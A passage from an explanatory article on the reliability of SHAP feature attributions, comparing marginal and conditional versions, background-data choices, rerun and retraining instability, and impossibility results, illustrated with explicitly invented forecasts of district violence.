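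That difference makes it possible to hide a feature from marginal SHAP. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (*Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, 2020) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet the marginal value for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes more extreme cases, in which models rely solely on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs but behave differently on other inputs, so marginal SHAP gives the feature no attribution.

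Marginal SHAP can also mislead when nobody is trying to hide anything. Frye and colleagues generated cases with 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of cases, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers with perfect accuracy. They considered an explanation of an outlier correct if it gave those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more, while conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP mixes values from different cases, which breaks the correlations between features, so its calculation was creating more outliers.

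### Which version is right?

Sundararajan and Najmi think the uniqueness theorem doesn't help with this choice, and they found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's version. Crediting features in one fixed order also satisfies all three of its properties. In the original district, the order deaths, drought, low trust gives 20, 10 and 20 points instead of 28, 10 and 12. Ruling this out requires a fourth property, symmetry, which says that features that contribute equally must get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi favour replacing unknown features with values from one chosen reference case, and prove that this is the only method that satisfies a longer list of properties stated in terms of the model itself.

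Janzing and colleagues defend marginal SHAP because a model's inputs cause its output. They argue that measuring what one input contributes requires changing that input and letting the others vary as they normally do. Under the conditional formula, learning about the drought can also change the likely death toll, in which case the change in the average forecast mixes the effects of both. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal formula the correct one, so they regard later attempts to "improve" the approximation as a mistake.

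One of those attempts was by Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that a coalition's value should be the best guess at the prediction when only the features in the coalition are known. Under squared error, the usual measure, that is the average prediction given those features. A forecaster who knows there is a drought but assumes a typical death toll ignores what the drought implies about the toll. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming the features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

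Frye and colleagues answer the complaint about features the model doesn't use by arguing that conditional SHAP measures how the model depends on the information in a feature, whichever column that information comes from. They tested this on a drug-use survey, using a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 coalitions of features and calculated Shapley values from the gains in accuracy. The results agreed with conditional SHAP for the original model. This is good evidence that conditional SHAP shows which features are informative, but a feature can be informative even if the model doesn't use it.

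The experiments on both sides tend to use a standard of correctness that already favors one version. Janzing and colleagues scored the two versions on linear models, taking each feature's weight times its distance from average as the true attribution, which is what marginal SHAP computes for such models. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against the conditional values. In the outlier test, Frye and colleagues based the correct answer on how they had generated the data, but the model could have detected the outliers in some other way.

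Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the use. In their first example, a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking can include features the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect. This result was nearly guaranteed for this kind of model, but a refused applicant would care about lowering the predicted risk.

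Chen and colleagues' other example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model with Lasso, a method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it shared credit with genes that the model had dropped. This is useful here because the researcher wants to understand the biology rather than this particular model. But marginal SHAP worked about as well when the model was trained with a method that spreads weight among correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while the conditional SHAP calculation took six hours.

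Besides taking time to compute, the conditional averages are themselves estimates. If no other district has exactly this one's rainfall, death toll or trust score, the only matching case for any coalition is the district itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Treating similar cases as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the cases have to be. Aas and colleagues fit statistical distributions to the data, Frye and colleagues train a neural network, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained for tables of data. In each case the explanation depends on a second model that could be wrong. The path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP does not solve the problem either. Aas and colleagues found it potentially very inaccurate when features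 are dependent, and in Frye and colleagues' drug survey its results were closer to marginal SHAP.

Usage remains divided between the conditional and marginal versions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent TreeSHAP releases default to the marginal one when given background data. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlations are structural, for example because one column is calculated from another.

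That seems right for an official who wants to know what the model used to reach 60%, provided someone checks how often the calculation relies on districts that could not exist. Conditional SHAP is more useful to an auditor who suspects that a model has recovered an excluded feature from others. Chen and colleagues showed that it can give credit to a feature the model does not include, in their case body mass index in a model of mortality. They note, however, that a simple analysis of correlations can also find features that stand in for an excluded one.

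### Malware detection

This problem is extreme in malware detection, where many features reflect the same underlying fact. A detector may examine a Windows program without running it, using counts of byte values, the text strings in the file, its headers and the functions it imports. If the program's author has packed it (compressed or encrypted its contents to hide them), most of these features change together. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove four results about SHAP in this setting in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*

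Marginal SHAP combines some groups of features from one file with the rest from another. When the groups are dependent, the resulting mix of files differs from the one in the real data. The detector may then have to score a file with the byte counts of a packed program and the strings of an ordinary one. The detector's training doesn't ensure that it behaves sensibly on such files, but it may still do so, so the attributions aren't necessarily wrong.

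The other three concern conditional SHAP. Suppose $m$ features each reveal the same hidden fact, and the model uses only one of them. The first of these features to be added to the known set provides all the information, and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit. With ten such features, a feature that would have an attribution of 0.50 on its own gets 0.05, and an analyst skimming the top of the chart could miss it.

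A looser connection also gives credit to a proxy, a feature the model doesn't use but that carries information about one it does. With two features, the proxy gets half the difference between the average output for cases that share its value and the average output overall. For drought in the earlier example, that is half of 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.20.

Drought's attribution can also change sign. If the same model were used in a country where drought and violence agreed only 10% of the time, the attribution would be half of (0.10 − 0.50), or −0.20. The model, the district's two values and the prediction would be the same in both countries, but drought would appear to raise the forecast in one chart and lower it in the other.

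Mohseni and colleagues trained malware detectors with XGBoost and LightGBM, a similar library. On the EMBER-2018 dataset, both reached an AUC of 0.990, meaning that they scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99% of the time. When the researchers added one exact copy of each of 20 features, the originals' total attribution in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, compared with the 50% predicted by the formula. The copies received 2.26, and accuracy did not change.

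The results stop matching the formula as the number of copies grows. With 100 copies, an original feature should lose about 99% of its credit, but the loss in LightGBM, averaged over settings from 1 to 100 copies, was about 44.6%. In XGBoost, the average was 37.9% and the median was 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80%, and some briefly gained credit.

Mohseni and colleagues attribute these patterns to the way each library chooses among identical columns when it builds its trees. That explanation conflicts with their statement that they held the detectors fixed. A finished tree ensemble has no splits on a column added later, so the copies can only have entered the trees through retraining. If the retrained detector does read the copies, attributions that credit them describe it accurately. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can change attributions greatly without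 changing accuracy, but it does not test the proof about features that the model never reads.

The proofs hold without the experiment, and they suggest a partial remedy. When $m$ features share the credit for one fact, their shares still add up to the full amount. Aas and colleagues propose summing the attributions of dependent features and reporting one figure for the group. An analyst is less likely to overlook one large bar for "signs of packing" than ten small ones. Grouping still leaves unrealistic files in the marginal calculation, and someone has to decide which features belong together.

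### Compared with whom?

Filling in unknown features also requires choosing the cases that supply the values, called the background data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on social science research which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen, asking "Why P rather than Q?" In SHAP, the background data serves as Q, so a prediction is explained by contrast with those cases.

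Suppose a linear model's forecast of violence, in percentage points, is 5 plus half the number of recent deaths plus half the percentage by which rainfall fell short. A district with 80 deaths and a 30% shortfall gets 5 + 40 + 15 = 60. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average.

| Background data | Average deaths | Average shortfall | Base value | Attribution to deaths | Attribution to drought |
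|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 4 | 6% | 10% | +38 | +12 |
| Neighbouring districts | 90 | 10% | 55% | −5 | +10 |

Compared with the whole country, the district's predicted risk is high mainly because of its many deaths. Compared with its neighbours, it is slightly high because of drought, and its death toll lowers the prediction. Both sets of values are correct. A minister deciding which region should get peacekeepers probably needs the national comparison, while a regional commander choosing between adjacent districts needs the local one.

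*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who receives the explanation should choose the comparison group deliberately, rather than leaving it as a technical detail of the software. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a refused loan. If the reference case has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change, such as finishing high school. They acknowledge that choosing a reference case takes extra thought and that sometimes no choice is clearly best.

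The choice of background data can also hide a feature's effect. If everyone in the background data belongs to the applicant's ethnic group, marginal SHAP assigns ethnicity a value of zero, even if the model penalises that group heavily. An auditor therefore needs to know who was in the comparison group before interpreting a small attribution.

Narrowing the comparison to similar cases doesn't necessarily make an explanation local. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that two models can behave identically around a case and still have arbitrarily different SHAP values, because the calculation also uses the model's behaviour far from that case. The paper's alternative makes small random changes to the case and measures how much knowing each feature reduces the variation in the output. This keeps the explanation local, but it measures only how sensitive the forecast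 is near the case. It doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the forecast, so it cannot explain why a district is 50 points above average.

### A checklist for reporting the choices

The same model and case can produce many different charts, so readers need to know which choices produced the one they see. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a list of ten things to report. The table applies their list to the original three-feature district.

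| Item | What to state | The district's 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, its training data and the number being explained | Probability of violence next quarter |
| 2. Features and display | What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling | Three separate features, in percentage points |
| 3. Reference | The background data or reference case | A sample of districts from the whole country |
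| 4. Value function | Marginal, conditional or a single reference case | Marginal |
| 5. Coalitions | How the method covers or samples them | All eight |
| 6. Properties | Which mathematical guarantees hold | Local accuracy, missingness, consistency |
| 7. Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and error | Exact for this background sample |
| 8. Sanity check | The result of randomizing the model or its data | Not done |
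| 9. Fidelity and stability | At least one measure of each | Not done |
| 10. Known failures | Those likely to apply here | Deaths and drought may be correlated |

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Items 3 and 4 take one line each and would resolve many of the ambiguities described above. The two entries marked "not done" are also useful because they stop readers from assuming someone has tested the chart.

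Their own example is a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained by marginal TreeSHAP with 1,000 background cases. They disclose that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and warn that marginal SHAP understates their joint effect. They do not say how much the attributions would change under conditional SHAP, which a lender would need to know before telling an applicant that income was the main reason for a refusal. They also report that the values have no sampling error, but this is true only for those 1,000 background cases, and another 1,000 would give somewhat different values.

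## Checking whether the explanation repeats

Suppose an analyst explains the district's 60% forecast five times, each time with a new sample of 100 districts as background data. The model and the district's own figures stay the same. These results, in percentage points, are invented.

| Run | Base value | Recent deaths | Drought | Low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 27 | 12 | 10 |
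| 3 | 9 | 29 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 27 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | 26 | 10 | 12 |

Every row adds up to 60. Recent deaths always come first, but low trust comes second in three runs and drought in the other two. An official who saw only run 2 would think that drought contributed more than low trust, the opposite of the ranking in run 1.

Explanations can vary for three reasons. SHAP estimators often draw random samples of background cases and feature coalitions. Retraining can produce a model that predicts equally well but uses the features differently. Another explanation method may use a different rule to divide the same prediction among the features. More computation reduces sampling error, but it can't remove differences caused by retraining or by the choice of method.

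### Rerunning SHAP on the same model

Explanation multiplicity means that repeated runs of the same procedure explain one prediction differently. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it on four public datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). The researchers trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models and two kinds of neural network, including the FT-Transformer, which is designed for tabular data. They then explained predictions for held-out cases with KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, using 100 background cases, as is common in the SHAP package's tutorials.

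Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, for the model and the explainer. To measure estimation noise, they kept one trained model and drew five background samples. To measure the effect of retraining, they kept the explainer's seed fixed and varied the model's. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case.

They compared each pair in three ways. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in attribution. Top-three Jaccard distance depends only on which features are in each top three. It is 0 if both explanations have the same three, 0.5 if one feature differs and 1 if all three do. Rank-biased overlap compares the full rankings, giving more weight to the top. The table shows how often the leading features changed for the FT-Transformer, the model with the least stable top threes, when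 only the explainer's seed varied.

| Dataset | Cases whose leading feature differed in any of five runs | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

To judge which differences were large, Hwang and colleagues simulated random explanations. For Euclidean distance, they spread a total attribution of 0.4 over the features at random, with most of it on the top third. For rankings, they randomly scrambled two copies of a shared ranking, keeping large departures from it rare. Almost no real pair of explanations was further apart in Euclidean distance than this baseline, but up to 49% of pairs differed more than the baseline in their top three features.

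Part of that contrast comes from the baselines. The top-three threshold was so low that replacing one feature crossed it, so the 49% is the share of pairs with different top threes. The formula for Euclidean distance gives a threshold of about 12.5 percentage points for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments and most predicted risks are probably small. The counts of changed leading features are easier to interpret because they need no baseline.

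Still, two explanations can be a small distance apart and rank the features differently. In the invented table, runs 1 and 2 are 3 points apart, and so are runs 3 and 5, but the order of drought and low trust changes only in the first pair. If the top two features are $g$ points apart, the top feature can change when the explanation moves by just over $g/\sqrt{2}$. Recent deaths lead the district's chart by 16 points, so changing the top feature would take a move of more than 11 points. With a lead of half a point, a move of 0.4 points is enough.

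Explanations can vary between runs even when the model is confident. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The feature for number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case, since the typical applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs. Across the datasets, explanations generally varied more for predictions between 40% and 60% than for those above 90% or below 10%, but several models showed the reverse on Give Me Some Credit.

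Larger background samples make explanations more repeatable. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. The calculation already covered all 1,024 coalitions, so computing exact Shapley values on each sample would not have removed the variation. On German Credit, KernelSHAP sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. Even with all 790 training cases as background, about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks had different top three features.

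A way to make explanations more repeatable with less computation is to cluster the background data with K-Means and use one representative per cluster. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89% of the clustered explanations had different top three features from the explanation calculated with the full training data, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size.

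The shift arises because a model's prediction for an average case can differ from the average of its predictions. Suppose a model predicts 10% for districts with up to 30 deaths and 50% for the rest. Two districts with 0 and 40 deaths have an average prediction of 30%, but if clustering replaces them with one representative district with 20 deaths, the model predicts 10%. Clustering therefore changes SHAP's comparison, and repeating the calculation with the same clusters will not reveal the change.

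### Retraining the model

On the two smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did, while on the two larger ones the background sample mattered more. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models vary more when they learn from limited data.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found a similar pattern in a small dataset of 569 breast tumour samples with 30 features. They ranked the features by average SHAP value and called a pair unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background cases per run and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, so a steadier estimator would have removed little of the instability.

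Features are most likely to swap places when they are strongly correlated and about equally important. In XGBoost models of the same data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models can favour either of two overlapping features, no ranking can always be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. A faithful ranking has to change when retraining changes which feature the model favours. A ranking can stay stable only by leaving the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

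Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. For the two tumour measures, this reduced the rate of swaps from 45% to 30%. They report no swaps with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they had one average and nothing to compare it with. The average also describes a group of models, but an applicant or an official may need to know about the one that made the prediction.

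Changing the type of model can change the explanation more than changing the seed does. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons. Logistic regression was less accurate on average (79.2%, against 82.7% for XGBoost), so some of these comparisons are between models of unequal accuracy.

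Thackshanaramana also found perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different seeds and concluded that retraining noise explained none of the disagreement. But Caraker and colleagues point out that XGBoost produces the same model for every seed unless the user turns on random sampling of rows or columns. Thackshanaramana used default settings, so the test probably compared identical models.

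SHAP values can change after retraining without any fault in SHAP. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should reveal differences between models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that image classifiers trained from different random starting points often had markedly different attributions even when they chose the same class. Each explanation may be right about its own model, but it is a mistake to present one as the only explanation the data supports.

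### Switching to another method

Before this work on reruns, researchers concentrated on disagreement between explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

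Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in each input. They used four datasets, of which two were tabular, one contained news articles and one contained images. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Sampling noise was not the main cause, since they increased the sample sizes until the results settled and calculated KernelSHAP exactly for this dataset. The methods agreed less on news text, but LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images when both scored the same large patches.

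In a separate study, participants who saw conflicting explanations often chose between them based on a method's reputation or their own intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five described no way to resolve them. Choosing the explanation that looks right can hide the surprising behaviour that an explanation is supposed to reveal.

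Some disagreements disappear once we know what each method measures. In the earlier linear model, a gradient gives deaths a positive score because each additional death raises the forecast, while SHAP gave them −5 points in the comparison with neighbouring districts. Both scores are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

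*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Scoring reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a score called the Explanation Reliability Index. It starts with drift, the average distance between an explanation and the versions produced after small, ordinary changes. The score is

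$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{drift}}$$

so an explanation that never changes gets 1. Separate versions measure drift after adding noise to the inputs, merging redundant features, retraining the model, shifting the data slightly or moving to the next point in time.

Comparing explanations for slightly different inputs and for successive forecasts can reveal instability that reruns with new seeds miss. A recorded death toll may be off by two or three, and an official who gets a forecast every quarter will want to know whether a new explanation reflects a real change. But some differences are justified. If a model's forecast jumps at 20 deaths, the explanations for 19 and 21 should differ.

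The score also depends on the units. Runs 1 and 2 in the invented table are 3 percentage points apart, which would give a score of 0.25. If the same distance is written as a probability, it is 0.03 and the score is 0.97. In the published results, one drift value for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for a distance and would put the score above its maximum. The best-performing method, MCIR, has zero drift in every test by construction. For these reasons, the separate drift measurements seem more useful than a ranking of methods by score.

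Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that reliability isn't enough. An explainer that returns the same numbers for every case gets a perfect reliability score but provides no information. In real software, an analyst might accidentally swap the labels for drought and low trust, and every rerun would repeat the error. A stable explanation still needs a separate test of fidelity.

### A procedure for reruns

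The following procedure works for a single prediction. It holds fixed the value function, the output scale and the population that supplies the background data, because changing any of them changes what the SHAP values measure.

1. Use an exact method if the model allows it, such as TreeSHAP for a tree ensemble or all the coalitions for a model with few features. If the background data is a sample, the values can still change with the sample.
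2. Run the explanation at least five times with new seeds for both background cases and coalitions, and check that the seeds take effect. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's coalition seed did not control the sampling in their setup.
3. Enlarge the background sample, and the coalition sample if there is one, until the variation between runs is smaller than the gaps between features that matter to the decision.
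4. Report an interval for each attribution, each feature's highest and lowest rank, and how often it made the top three. With five runs, the interval should be the full range, since five is too few to estimate a 95% interval well.
5. Retrain the model at least five times on different samples of the training data, keep the models that predict about equally well on held-out cases, and explain the same case with each.
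6. Withhold any ranking that does not survive these checks.

Repeating the explanation for one decision takes little computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once, or roughly ten seconds per borrower.

Reruns also help distinguish a real change in an explanation from noise. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into bands before passing them to a fixed model, then compared the change in each explanation with the variation from reruns alone. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its rerun noise in all six versions of the test, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the reruns, LIME's noise could have been mistaken for an effect of the age bands.

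Here is how the procedure might turn out for the district. All the figures are invented, and the attributions are in percentage points.

| Check | Recent deaths | Drought | Low trust | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples of 100 districts | 26 to 29 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 | Low trust in three runs, drought in two |
| Five samples of 1,000 districts | 27.6 to 28.4 | 9.7 to 10.3 | 11.6 to 12.3 | Low trust in all five |
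| Five retrained models | 26 to 30 | 9 to 13 | 9 to 12 | Drought in three models, low trust in two |

With larger samples, the original model's attribution for low trust is consistently slightly higher than its attribution for drought. That order changes across equally good retrained models, so the analyst should not tell an official that low trust matters more than drought in this district. The sum of the two attributions is steadier, at 21 to 24 points across the retrained models. The analyst could report that recent deaths contributed most in every run and every model, that drought and low trust together added a little over 20 points, and that it is unclear which of those two contributed more.

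## Testing whether attributions show what the model relies on

An explanation can stay the same on every rerun and still give an official a false belief about the model. *Explainability in action*, an assessment of explanation methods on healthcare data, recommends SHAP for auditing tree models when the attributions must add up exactly, or almost exactly, to the prediction. Exact SHAP values have this kind of fidelity by construction. People who read a chart usually assume a stronger kind, but even exact values don't guarantee that the model relies on a feature with a large attribution for that prediction, that it doesn't rely on a feature with a zero attribution, or that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would raise the forecast.

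### A feature that fixes the forecast and gets zero

A hypothetical model forecasts the number of violent incidents in a district next month based on whether the border crossing is open and whether the market is open. Each is open half the time, independently of the other.

| Border crossing | Market | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 1 |
| Open | Closed | 1 |
| Closed | Open | 0 |
| Closed | Closed | 4 |

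In a district where the crossing and the market are both open, the forecast is 1. An open crossing is enough to produce that forecast, whether or not the market is open.

The base value is the average of the four forecasts, 1.5. Knowing only that the crossing is open gives an expected forecast of 1, and knowing only that the market is open gives 0.5. Adding the crossing first lowers the expected forecast from 1.5 to 1, while adding it second raises the forecast from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so the crossing's SHAP value is 0. Adding the market first lowers the expected forecast by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so the market's SHAP value is −0.5.

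These values correctly sum to −0.5, because the forecast is half an incident below average. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree because the features are independent, and there is no sampling error. Yet an official who relied on the chart to decide which feature to watch would choose wrongly, because closing the crossing would change the forecast from 1 to 0, while closing the market would leave it at 1.

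João Marques-Silva and his colleagues have published examples like this since 2023. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) review them and answer some objections, including that the examples depend on yes-or-no inputs and a handful of possible outputs. In response, they include a model with two continuous features and another whose output changes continuously and at a limited rate. In both, the only feature that can change the prediction on its own gets a SHAP value of zero.

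Létoffé and colleagues judge SHAP against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the example, the crossing is sufficient by itself and the market is not, so the only minimal sufficient set contains just the crossing. The crossing is therefore relevant and the market irrelevant, the reverse of what the SHAP values suggest. For numerical predictions, the analyst also has to choose how much a prediction can change and still count as the same.

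As a remedy, they keep Shapley's rule but change the value function so that a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. This gives the crossing all the credit and the market none. They compared this version with ordinary SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, using rank-biased overlap, where 1 means identical rankings at the top. The average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises. The paper defines a "misleading" score as one that departs from logical relevance, so a low overlap counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts that standard.

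### What a zero can mean

SHAP measures a difference from an average, so a zero does not mean that a variable is irrelevant. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) make this point about attribution methods in general in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. When the reference is the average state, a variable near its average rightly receives a small attribution. In the earlier linear model, a district with the national average of four deaths gets a SHAP value of zero for deaths, although each additional death would add half a point to the forecast. The zero is correct because the death toll does not set this district apart from the average.

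If this reply is right, the formula is sound but the usual reading of the chart is wrong. A feature can get a zero because the model never uses it, because it is at its average, or, as with the crossing, because its large effects cancel. The bar has no length in any of these cases, and only further runs of the model can tell them apart. The market's −0.5 calls for the same caution, because it reflects districts where the crossing is closed and an open market makes a big difference, and this district isn't one of them.

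Logical relevance also has weaknesses. It requires a guarantee over every possible combination of inputs, so a single combination that never occurs in practice can make a feature count as relevant. Létoffé and colleagues offer a version that checks only a sample of cases, which avoids this problem but makes the answer depend on the sample. Their corrected scores also have no sign, so they can't show whether drought pushed a forecast up or down. An official who wants to know which inputs are enough to keep a forecast the same needs something like logical relevance, while one who wants to know why a forecast is above average needs something like SHAP.

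Constructed examples show that exact SHAP values can mislead, but not how often they do in models people actually train.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues address a whole class of models at once. They consider someone who uses a feature's attribution to infer how the model behaves near the case, including whether a slightly higher value would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

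Two invented models with a single feature show the difficulty. Both forecast the risk of violence, in percent, from the shortfall in rainfall.

| Shortfall | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Suppose the background data consists of four districts, with shortfalls of 0%, 10%, 50% and 60%, and both models have a base value of 20%. For a district with a 30% shortfall, both models forecast 40%, so drought's attribution is +20 points in each. But a slightly worse drought would raise the forecast in model A and lower it in model B. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it depends on the forecasts for this district and for districts with very different shortfalls, not on how the forecast changes near 30%.

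The theorem generalises this example to every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. *Completeness* is another name for local accuracy, the rule about the sum of the attributions. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

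There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the feature can vary around the case, and some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

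Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the case. For any SHAP value drought might receive, the class contains two models that both give it that value, but near the case one model's forecast rises with drought and the other's falls.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence in the language of statistical tests. Suppose a user has some rule for turning an attribution into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". Let the rule's specificity be its lowest chance of being right across all the rising models, and its sensitivity the lowest chance across all the falling ones. Then

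$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" scores 1 + 0. Both strategies ignore the model, yet no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total. In this worst-case sense, the inference is no better than random guessing, but this doesn't imply that SHAP misleads people half the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions outside the worst case by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution could have predicted how the output changed. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed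 close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, which makes sense because they measure the model's behaviour near the case. On images, every method performed close to chance.

These results make it risky to use SHAP values to decide what to change. The paper gives a medical example in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The same inference fails for the border crossing.

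### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where anyone who knows a feature's average can work out its weight from its marginal SHAP value, unless the feature is exactly at its average. More generally, it does not apply when the user knows enough about the model to rule out the cases the theorem depends on, such as knowing that the forecast can only rise as deaths rise.

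The theorem also concerns only conclusions drawn from the attributions for a single case. An analyst who plots drought's SHAP values for hundreds of districts against their rainfall has more information than the theorem assumes, although interactions can still blur the pattern. The theorem also doesn't cover features with only two values, like the border crossing, which need separate examples. Tree ensembles don't fit its assumptions exactly, because their outputs move in steps, but the same problem can arise, since it is easy to build models A and B out of steps.

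The theorem also does not show that SHAP values are inaccurate measures of how far a forecast is from average. Drought's +20 correctly accounts for that distance in both models.

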